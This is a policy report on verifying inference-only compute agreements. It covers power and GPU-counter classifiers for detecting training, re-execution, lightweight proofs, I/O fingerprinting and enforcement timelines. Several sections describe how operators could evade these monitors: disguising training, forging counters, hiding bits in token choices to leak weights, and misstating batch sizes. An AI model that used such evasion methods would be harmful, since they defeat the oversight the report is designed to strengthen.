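A monitor looks for side effects of training because it can't see a model's weights change. Training uses more energy per token than inference. At the end of each training step, the chip's power dips briefly because the optimizer's update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. In a large run, thousands of chips also pause together to exchange gradients.

A single reading isn't enough. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately awkward jobs on an H100, none of which trained anything. In 101 of them, the chip did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as it does in training. Language models reading prompts were among these. The pattern over time is more informative, and researchers teach software to recognise it in four steps:

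1. They run jobs that they know to be training, inference or something else, and record the signals.
2. They cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and reduce each to a list of numbers, such as the average power, how much it varies and how regularly it repeats.
3. A program learns from these labelled windows. A common choice is a random forest, which consists of several hundred decision trees that each cast a vote.
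4. For each new window, the program estimates the probability that the machine is training, and raises an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more training but also causes more false alarms.

### Where the sensor sits

The closest place to measure is inside the chip. Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters for power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the processor and memory are, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the job. Anyone who relies on the counters has to trust the software that reads them.

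An inspector can avoid relying on that software by measuring from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single GPU in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. The probe picks up the magnetic field of the current, so the inspector only has to trust the probe and make sure nobody interferes with it.

A third option is to meter the power supplied to a rack or a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in simulations. One meter could cover thousands of chips, but its readings would combine the power used by all their jobs.

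Slow readings from the built-in counters show roughly how large a model is and how busy it is, but not what anyone asked it or what it answered. Fast probes call for more caution, because other research cited by Gargiulo and Kulp used physical measurements to expose a model's design and weights, and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own probe took 10 million readings a second, but cutting that rate 256-fold lowered their classifier's accuracy only from 97% to 95%. An agreement could therefore cap the sampling rate and lose little accuracy, though nobody has established which rate would be slow enough to protect the recipient's data.

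### How accurate are the classifiers?

| | Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine built-in counters | Current in one GPU's power cables | Power draw of a data centre |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20, though 2 may be enough |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one GPU | Simulated power traces |
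| Main result | 98.2% of windows classified correctly | 97% of ordinary recordings classified correctly | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Detection of the hardest disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs over a day |

The June study has the broadest evidence. Of its 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 30-second windows, the classifier correctly labelled 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of everything else as training. When trained on ordinary jobs from eight of the study's nine GPU models, it was over 99% accurate on the ninth, so an inspector might not need a new classifier for every site.

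Every run used at most eight GPUs in a single machine, whereas a frontier training run uses many thousands. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since the classifier caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, even when it was disguised. But nobody has tested the classifier on a large cluster serving thousands of users.

Gargiulo and Kulp covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier had to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart, and they tested it on models it hadn't seen before. However, all their inference recordings were of models reading prompts, never writing replies. A chatbot service spends much of its time writing, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would recognize a large part of an inference-only recipient's work.

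The October study needs much simpler equipment. During a large training run, the chips pause together, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues track it with software that divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually. The power meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

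Kimpson and colleagues haven't tried this on a real data centre. They based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they devised the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against recorded traces. The false-alarm rate depends on what the meter records during inference, so it is their least certain result.

### How much does disguise help?

A recipient that wants to break the agreement can disguise its training by changing how it runs. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. At first, the classifier had been trained only on undisguised jobs, and some disguises went undetected almost every time. After it was trained on a variety of disguises, it detected an average of 95% of training hidden by new kinds of disguise.

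The 43–87% range comes from the last round, in which the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. That is a severe test, but secrecy also has a drawback, because an honest recipient would want to know how the provider judges its machines. The more the provider discloses, the more a dishonest recipient learns too.

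In the September study, a classifier trained on three kinds of disguise detected the fourth at least 99% of the time for all but one kind, which it detected only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimizer's update raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so 98% is probably too optimistic for one the inspector hasn't anticipated.

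Disguising training also slows it, by 28–69% for the four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. The method that worked best against the building's power meter hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but in a small experiment it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. If the same increase held at larger scale, the 17-day training run on 10,000 chips would take about 33 days.

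The extra time gives an inspector more chances to notice the training, but it doesn't always help. In simulations, the meter detected 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have evaded the same test no matter how long it ran. A recipient with plenty of spare compute might accept the slowdown, but one with a small allotment would struggle to train anything useful.

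### Ordinary jobs that look like training

Classifiers recognise training by its pattern of activity, and other jobs can produce the same pattern. Kimpson and colleagues tried three classification methods on five simulated loads that don't train a model. Although each method's threshold allowed only 1% false alarms on their standard inference load, all three labelled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

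Two of the loads are unlikely in normal operation. One does all the work of training but discards the update, and the other calculates gradients without using them. The remaining three are more plausible: a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that bulk inference may have a training-like rhythm. A health ministry that summarises its patient records overnight could therefore set off a false alarm.

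Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two classifiers published with the September study to new recordings from the same type of GPU. The classifier trained on disguised examples caught all three disguised training runs in one group, but also labelled every window of ordinary prompt-reading as training. The classifier trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but missed one of the disguised runs entirely.

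The comparison puts the classifiers at some disadvantage, because Kimpson used different measuring equipment and a model with only 168 million weights. But inspectors would also meet models and equipment that their classifier wasn't trained on, so they would have to test it on each recipient's normal work before relying on it, and again whenever that work changed. Kimpson prefers to check whether the current matches recordings of the work the recipient has declared.

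### How many alarms would be false?

Even a small error rate causes many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose that an inspector monitors 100,000 runs and that one in 1,000 is training. At the June study's rates, the classifier would catch 99 of the 100 training runs. It would also flag 3.06% of the 99,900 others, or about 3,057. The ratio is

(0.0306 × 0.999) / (0.989 × 0.001) ≈ 31 false alarms for each true detection.

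About 3% of alarms would therefore be correct. In the study, 97% were correct, because more than half of the runs were training. The classifier is equally good in both cases, but a recipient that keeps to an inference-only agreement does almost no training for it to detect.

The error rates apply to 30-second windows, and a machine produces 2,880 windows a day. If the inspector treated each window separately, an honest recipient with 10,000 GPUs would trigger about 880,000 false alarms a day. That is too many to investigate, so the inspector would have to combine evidence from many windows before acting.

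Combining windows can greatly reduce false alarms. In the October simulations, a test that added up the evidence over a day raised false alarms for about 0.15% of data centres that weren't hiding a training run. If one data centre in 1,000 were hiding one under the strongest disguise, the inspector would get one or two false alarms for each true detection instead of 31. But this calculation assumes that errors in different windows are independent. A service that looks like training at noon will probably still look like training five minutes later, so the errors will add up instead of cancelling out.

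An alarm can therefore start an inquiry but can't prove a breach. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate but which doesn't mean the state has violated its agreement. The recipient might have made a mistake or have a legitimate reason for the unusual activity. If a provider automatically cut off access after every alarm, it would mostly punish honest recipients, whose hospitals would lose service each time.

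### When the alarm is right

A classifier may correctly detect training that the agreement allows. Justen's looser variant, for example, permits fine-tuning below a compute threshold. Under that rule, the health ministry's five-hour job on an eight-chip server would still set off an alarm, and the inspector would need to know how large the job was to tell whether it was a breach.

Power readings are a poor guide to how much computing a machine is doing, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the data and on the precision of the numbers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. They found that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity without its total energy use looking suspicious. In the worst case, energy readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal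 to 116% of capacity, because that work might use a faster number format than the declared work. Several further conditions, including the ability to re-run the declared work, reduced the limit to about 6%.

Even a perfect classifier would not flag a recipient who used shared machines to generate outputs for distillation or attempts for reinforcement learning, because those machines would be doing inference.

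### Customers and owners

How far an inspector can trust the readings depends on who controls the machines. A cloud customer usually controls its own programs but not the operating system or the hardware. The provider reads the counters, so the customer can disguise its training but can't alter the readings. A provider could start monitoring this way without new hardware. The readings are less reliable if the customer rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system, because it then has much the same control as an owner.

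An owner controls all the software between the counters and the inspector. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no trustworthy way to record how they are used. Someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. A dishonest owner therefore wouldn't need to disguise its training, and even an accurate classifier would do little to catch it.

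Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would make the counters usable in this case:

- **A tamper-resistant way to read the counters.** The monitoring software must get its values from a protected part of the chip or its firmware, where the owner can't replace them.
- **Signed messages.** A key built into the hardware must sign each reading. The messages also need protection against replay, so that the owner can't send yesterday's innocent readings again.
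- **Secure start-up.** The chip must confirm that the monitoring software and classifier are the approved versions, so that the owner can't install one that labels everything as inference.

Kimpson and colleagues write in the A100 study that the necessary tamper-resistant reading and verified monitoring firmware don't yet exist. Existing security features are only a partial substitute. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of ordinary processors. Nvidia doesn't claim that its "confidential computing" mode can withstand advanced physical attacks, which a government that owns the chips has the time and money to attempt.

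Monfared and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't require trusting the host or the GPU. The inspector sends the GPU puzzles that take a known time to solve. If the answers are late, the GPU is probably busy with something else. This could expose a supposedly idle GPU that is secretly working, but it doesn't identify the job. They describe the results as indications, not proof.

Until protected counters exist, an inspector who doesn't trust the owner needs a sensor outside the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp note that their probe would require physical access, its own tamper protection and probably continuous on-site monitoring. At one probe per GPU, as in their experiment, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 10,000. A meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper and easier to guard. But some data centres have equipment that smooths out swings in power demand. The meter would have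 to sit between that equipment and the chips, or it could miss the regular swings that training produces.

A recipient may also find an outside meter easier to accept than monitoring firmware. The meter only takes measurements, so the provider couldn't use it to stop the chips or reach the data on them. With firmware, the recipient would have to trust the provider that it did nothing besides monitoring. However, using a meter means letting foreign inspectors install it in a national data centre and check that it's still intact.

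Readings from inside and outside the chip are more useful together. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one of their test computers into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own power counter. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts on ordinary jobs, but 180 to 230 watts under several of the disguises, because they made the main processor work much harder. That extra work showed up in the plug's readings but not in the GPU's counters.

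## Can an inspector confirm what was run without seeing secrets?

Power meters and chip counters can suggest that a machine is training, but they can't show which model it ran or what anyone asked it. An inspector could find out by reading the files of the operator, meaning whoever runs the machines (the recipient, the provider or, in a treaty between rivals, each state in its own data centres). Few operators would allow that, because a recipient's prompts may contain medical records or cabinet papers, and a provider that installs a closed model abroad wants to keep the weights secret from both its host and inspectors.

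Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a claim about a computation while revealing little more than whether the claim is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed, sets out a detailed plan for doing this between states.

### From declaration to re-run

The central procedure is re-execution, which works as follows:

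1. The operator declares each job. The record names the model, the input, the output and the technical settings.
2. The operator commits to the record by sending the inspector its cryptographic hash, a number of typically 256 bits that software calculates from a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and changing one letter of the file would produce a different hash. So the operator keeps the record private but can't rewrite it later.
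3. The inspector picks a random sample of the hashes after receiving them.
4. The operator delivers the records behind those hashes to a protected facility. Computers there confirm that each record matches its hash, then run the declared model on the declared input.
5. The computers compare the new output with the declared one and tell the inspector whether they match.

An inference-only agreement could include a list of hashes of the permitted models' weights. The inspector could then confirm that a job used a permitted model without holding the weights. This would expose a recipient that loaded new versions of its own model for reinforcement learning. If it declared those versions, they wouldn't be on the list, and if it claimed to have used a permitted model, re-execution wouldn't reproduce the outputs. Re-execution wouldn't detect distillation, because a recipient that collects training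 data from a permitted model is running the inference it declares.

An operator might also declare results it never computed. It could run one prompt once, declare it a thousand times, and use the time saved for training. Each declared job would still pass if an inspector re-ran it. Exact copies are easy to spot if the operator hashes the prompt separately from the time of the job, but Baker and colleagues list detecting subtler forgeries as an open research problem.

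### How many jobs must the inspector check?

If a fraction *f* of the declared jobs is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false job is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of jobs are false and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false job is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Three hundred checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million, so the number of checks needn't grow with the data centre. As a rule of thumb, an inspector who wants 95% confidence needs about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of jobs that are false.

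Large training runs are easy to catch this way. The run in the earlier example would occupy a 10,000-chip cluster for 17 days. If the owner spread it over six months and disguised it as inference, about a tenth of the declared chip time would be false. If the jobs were all the same size, 30 checks would probably catch it. To keep the false share to 1%, the owner would have to spread the run over almost five years.

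Small jobs are much harder to find with random checks. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about six millionths of the cluster's time in a month, so an inspector would need roughly half a million checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. That is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their plan to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Random checks alone can't enforce an agreement that forbids all training, however small.

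Jobs also differ in size, so the inspector should sample them in proportion to declared chip time. If every job had an equal chance of selection, an operator could hide one very large, falsely declared job among a million chatbot replies.

If lost files and software faults caused 1% of truthful records to fail, even an honest operator would have a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks, and would fail three on average. Re-runs therefore have to reproduce the original results very reliably.

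### Rounding errors

Until recently, confirming exactly what was run seemed difficult because repeating a calculation can give slightly different results. AI chips round the result of each addition, so *a* + (*b* + *c*) can differ slightly from (*a* + *b*) + *c*. A chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). Engineers often treated the resulting differences as random noise. If an inspector has to accept approximate matches, a dishonest operator could hide messages in a model's outputs or slip extra work into a batch.

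Most of this noise is predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested standard inference software on a range of Nvidia chips and found that repeated runs under the same conditions matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models compressed to small integers, for which one piece of software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

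To make its results reproducible, an operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step, so the extra work for the operator should be negligible. If the model generates words partly at random, the operator also has to record the random numbers it used.

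The inspector may not have the same chips, and different generations round differently. In Cankaya's tests, the H100 and H200 gave identical results, but the A100's results differed. He therefore built an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding decision of an Nvidia chip. In most tests on parts of a model with 4 billion weights, it exactly matched the intermediate results of four types of chip. It also matched a pass through the whole model on the A100. It failed on some short texts on the H100, where Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine that the emulator doesn't cover.

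Cankaya estimated the computing power needed for checking but didn't measure it. Re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion weights would keep about three server processors busy for a day. He expects emulation to multiply that by at least ten, so the inspector would need about 30. Re-running 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would take several thousand processors. If the inspector had the right type of chip, the smaller job would take an eight-H100 server less than an hour, at the speeds assumed earlier for reading and writing text.

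Cankaya's figures give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of records are false, but they treat 3,200 requests, drawn from 50 batches of 64, as independent checks. If an operator falsified whole batches, the inspector would have only 50 independent checks, and the chance would drop to about 5%. The inspector could avoid this by checking one request from each of 3,200 batches, which would take about the same amount of emulation. This is possible because Cankaya found that a result depended on the number of other requests in the batch but never on their content.

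Long prompts leave a gap that is harder to close. When a model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the results, so a matching result would not show whether the operator had left extra requests out of its records. The emulator also covers only Nvidia chips and "dense" models, whereas most leading models are mixtures of experts. It can't reproduce training either, because common training software adds some numbers in whatever order they arrive. The training limit matters little for an inference-only agreement, where an honest recipient has no training to declare.

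### Proofs instead of re-runs

Re-running a job requires someone to bring the prompts and weights to the protected facility. Cryptographic proofs could make that unnecessary. The operator would send its answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the inspector would check the proof instead of re-running the job.

Full proofs are slow. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference on a consumer GPU. That is too slow for a chatbot, but an operator that had to prove only 300 sampled jobs could finish in about 32 hours. Larger models would take longer.

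One proposed method checks a small part of the computation. The operator commits to all the model's intermediate results. The inspector then picks one number in the output at random, asks for the numbers and weights that produced it, and checks that they do. The inspector then picks one of those numbers and repeats the process, layer by layer, back to the input. If the operator used a different model, some of these checks should fail.

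Anchuri and colleagues built this and tested it on the same GPU. Committing to the results took 5.8 milliseconds and checking them took 12.4. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. In tests on 25 pieces of text, it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the closely related base version every time. It also withstood several attempts to forge intermediate results. But an operator that altered one number in a layer would go undetected unless the inspector's path passed through that number. If a layer has 4,096 numbers, as many of Llama-2-7B's do, the chance of detection is at most 1 in 4,096 per path. The inspector would need over 12,000 paths to be 95% sure of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

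The method also isn't confidential. Each path exposes some of the model's weights and some of the intermediate results for the user's text. An inspector who kept the answers to tens of thousands of checks could reassemble most of the weights. This does no harm if the model is open, but if it is closed, the inspector would learn weights that the inspection is meant to keep secret.

The method may be more useful to recipients than to those inspecting them. A ministry that pays for access to a leading model cannot easily tell whether the provider is serving a cheaper one. Model substitution is the kind of cheating the method detects best, and a provider that could lose a national contract may not want to risk being caught on even one query. The provider would still have to let customers see some weights or use a slower proof that hides them.

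### Jobs that nobody declared

Re-runs and proofs can't detect a training run that an operator leaves out of its declarations. The operator might use undeclared time on known chips, or chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

To account for unknown chips, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, which are hard to find and may be small if the operator trains over ordinary networks. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, perhaps with an exemption for owners of small numbers of chips.

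Counting chips is easy if a provider has just shipped 10,000 to a recipient that had none. It is much harder between rivals, because many chips are already in use. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips in China has such a wide range that an inspector couldn't be confident that a first declaration was complete.

Once an inspector knows which chips an operator has, the inspector needs to account for how their time was used. A 10,000-chip cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs explain 6.9 million of them, 300,000 are unaccounted for. The training run in the example takes 4.2 million chip-hours, so an operator using only 300,000 unaccounted-for hours a month would need 14 months to complete it.

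But the inspector has to know how long each job should have taken. An operator might declare that its chips spent the whole month writing text at 4% of their peak speed. If they actually ran at 6%, they would have finished in two-thirds of the time and left 2.4 million chip-hours free. At that rate, the operator could complete the training run in less than two months. A re-run would find nothing wrong, because every declared job would be genuine.

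Exact reproduction would help here, because an operator that understated its batch size to explain why its work was slow would often fail the re-run. Power readings provide another check, within the limits described in the previous section. Baker and colleagues still list as unsolved the problem of estimating how fast a cluster should run a given job and how much power it should use.

### Fingerprinting what leaves the building

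An inspector could also monitor the data leaving the data centre, since a model trained in secret is of limited use if neither its weights nor its answers can get out unnoticed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the operator to show, in a protected facility, which declared job produced the data behind it. The operator could not do this for an answer from a secretly trained model, because no declared job would have produced it.

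Even if the content is hashed, an operator could hide messages in the technical labels on each packet of data, or in the gaps between packets. The device therefore overwrites the labels' free fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so neither can use them to send hidden messages. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, let each side watch what the other's equipment does without being able to interfere, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

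Nobody has built the hardware for this design. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues point out that banks, stock exchanges and armed forces already use similar parts at high speeds. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

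Storage looks affordable. By one calculation, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that writes 200 million tokens per second would require the inspector to keep 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator to keep 1,260 petabytes of data. The operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The calculation deliberately assumes a wasteful case, in which each token travels in its own packet. A 10,000-chip cluster writing 2 million tokens per second would need a hundredth of the storage.

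Some information could still get out. If re-runs only have to match approximately, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing between almost equally likely ones. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 10,000-chip cluster could send only 200 kilobits per second, so a 200-gigabyte weights file would take about three months. Requiring exact matches would prevent most of this leakage, provided the operator ran software that makes exact reproduction possible.

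The scheme works only if data can't leave the site any other way. The weights file fits on a portable drive, so guards would have to search everyone who leaves, and someone would have to look for hidden radio links and spare cables. The device also doesn't stop hidden work with small results, since a data centre could run a secret calculation for months and send out the answer in a few bytes.

### Six layers, and how ready they are

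No single method detects every way to cheat, so Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to provide largely independent evidence about declared jobs, undeclared jobs and hidden chips.

| Layer | What it relies on | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Limited versions exist, but a state could probably break them; older chips may need replacing |
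| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with declarations | Might fit existing chips; the taps and the analysis need development |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-execution | Might fit existing chips; needs sensors, protected facilities and better estimates of chip time |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
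| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use; outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Work from 2026 strengthens the technical layers but completes none of them. Exact reproduction makes the re-runs in the sensor layer more reliable, and lightweight proofs might replace some of those re-runs. The gateway device is a kind of network tap, but it monitors traffic only at the edge of the data centre. Baker and colleagues also want taps between the chips.

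They expect that evading the technical layers will remain possible until researchers make substantial progress. Chips are a particular worry. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Experts disagree widely about whether better hardware is achievable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates for mechanisms that would satisfy rival states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

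People are therefore the most practical source of evidence in the near term. A secret training run needs engineers who know about it, and a whistleblower can reveal it without any new technology. But whistleblowers take a far greater risk in an authoritarian state than in a country with independent courts, so the same whistleblower programme would produce less evidence about the authoritarian state.

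Several layers of verification are better than one only if they can detect the same violations. Baker and colleagues note that an operator that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point. If an inspector has a 95% chance of catching false declarations but a 20% chance of finding hidden chips, a determined violator will hide chips and face a 20% chance of getting caught. Re-running more of the declared work wouldn't raise that chance.

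### Whose secrets does an inspection expose?

The protected facility has to handle real prompts and real weights, so Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides divide control of it. The inspector's side supplies and runs the computers so that it can trust the results. The side whose data needs protecting controls the room, including every cable out, and searches people as they leave. It may also need to line the room with metal to block radio signals.

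The inspector receives only the test results. Three hundred pass-or-fail answers contain at most 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, which is far too little to copy a model or a patient database. But even one bit can be valuable if the inspector chooses the question. For example, a test that checked whether any prompt mentioned a certain submarine would leak something important with a single "yes". The data's owner will therefore want to read the test program first, but the more the owner knows about a test, the easier it is to cheat.

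Sharing compute makes inspection harder because the recipient and the provider may both have secrets in the same job. If the recipient runs an open model, the weights are public and only its prompts need protection. If it runs the provider's closed model, re-running the job to check it requires both the provider's weights and the recipient's prompts, and each side may want to hide its part from the other.

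Confidential computing is meant for such cases. Each side encrypts its data so that only an agreed program on particular hardware can read it, and the program releases only an agreed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the technique in safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology non-profit. Its protection may be good enough for a hospital and a cloud company that mostly trust each other. States might be able to break it, so for them the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

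The inspector's hashes need protection too, because although nobody can reverse a hash, an inspector can guess a text, hash it and check for a match. If each hash covers a single token, a table of about 200,000 entries lets the inspector read everything the model wrote. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess passages of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together. Including unpredictable details such as exact times would also make guessing harder.

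A recipient might ask to exempt its most sensitive work from inspection. This would be reasonable for a defence ministry, but any exemption could also be used to hide a training run. If a tenth of the 10,000-chip cluster were exempt, its owner could complete the example's training run there in less than six months. Separate machines for secret work would be safer for both sides, as long as there were too few of them for large-scale training.

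Even jobs that the inspector never picks create a risk. The operator has to keep every prompt and answer for as long as the agreement allows challenges, because it can't know which ones the inspector will choose. A clinic that would normally delete a patient's conversation after a week might have to store it for a year, and during that time hackers or its own government could get at it. A shorter challenge period would reduce that danger but give the inspector less time to follow up a suspicion.

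## What happens if the recipient or the provider breaks the terms?

A recipient might train a model on machines it promised to use only for inference, or a provider might switch off a recipient that has kept its promises. It's hard to guard against both, because a provider with an off switch that works fast enough to stop secret training could also use it to stop a hospital's software just as fast over a trade dispute.

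### From first question to shutdown

Many alarms about training are false, and even a failed re-run may only mean that someone lost a file. A provider that suspects a breach should therefore start by asking. The agreement could set out steps like these:

1. Within hours, the provider or inspector tells the recipient what looked wrong and asks for an explanation. Both sides keep their logs.
2. At the same time, the provider stops large files from leaving the suspect machines. A 200-gigabyte weights file needs less than three minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second line, so this can't wait for the explanation.
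3. The recipient explains, and hands over job records for the inspector to re-run. Most inquiries should end here.
4. If the explanation doesn't hold up, the provider pauses the suspect machines and leaves the others running.
5. If the inspector finds a breach, the provider ends the recipient's direct use of the machines and deletes any weights trained on them. Hospitals and other essential services move to an API.
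6. After a serious or repeated breach, the provider ends the agreement.

Moving to an API keeps the hospitals working and makes training impossible. The recipient loses some privacy, but that is better than having no service.

The provider can carry out any of these steps within minutes on its own machines. If those machines are in a data centre in the recipient's country, the government there can order the operator's staff to undo the steps. The provider can't take these steps on chips that the recipient owns unless the chips need a licence to run.

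People usually take much longer than machines to act on a breach. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data. It cut off some of the unit's services on 25 September, 50 days after the report. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. In 50 days, the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example could train its 100-billion-weight model almost three times.

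### How much training fits into the delay?

Let *C* be the amount of training that an agreement is meant to prevent, and *R* the speed of the cluster. Detection and response together have to take less than *C*/*R*. The example cluster runs at 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so it reaches 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days. It reaches 10^25 in 29 days. The table assumes that an inspector needs one day to notice the training.

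| Response after the first day | Total time | Training done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Provider pauses the machines at once | 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Five days for an explanation, one to arrange an inspection | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30 days' notice under a contract | 31 days | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips run until a 90-day licence expires | 91 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| No off switch; provider stops selling new chips | A year or more | At least 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

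The seven-day response would interrupt the example's 17-day training run. But the recipient could continue the run on other machines if it had already copied the unfinished weights elsewhere, which is another reason to block large files first.

These times may be too long. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and some developers now train in 8-bit. At 50% of peak 8-bit speed, the cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours.

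That amount is the limit on new training runs in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to stop the development of AI smarter than people. It gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain. If the governing council then calls for an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to open the site. In those six days, the cluster could do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of 8-bit training, five times the limit.

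Besides that procedure, the draft requires continuous verification at the data centre, and operators must power down any chips whose use the inspectors can't verify. For large clusters, it seems right to shut down the chips first and settle the dispute afterwards, though an honest recipient has most reason to fear this order.

A provider that wants to allow more time for argument can supply fewer chips. If the whole process takes a week, a cluster of up to about 4,100 H100s will stay below 10^24 FLOP before it stops, assuming 16-bit computation at 40% of peak speed. If the process takes a month, the limit is under 1,000 H100s.

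No response is fast enough to stop small jobs. The health ministry's forbidden fine-tuning would take the cluster 15 seconds, so the provider can only make it impossible beforehand or punish it afterwards. Punishment deters a recipient if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the gain. If inspectors would notice one such job in five, the recipient has to lose more than five times what it gained. Losing all access would easily be a large enough loss, but it would be far out of proportion to adapting a model to local medical guidelines. The agreement would do better to permit small jobs or set smaller penalties for them.

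### Withdrawals for outside reasons

Recipients have reasons to worry about the off switch even if they never break the rules. Several customers have lost digital services because of disputes that had nothing to do with how they used them:

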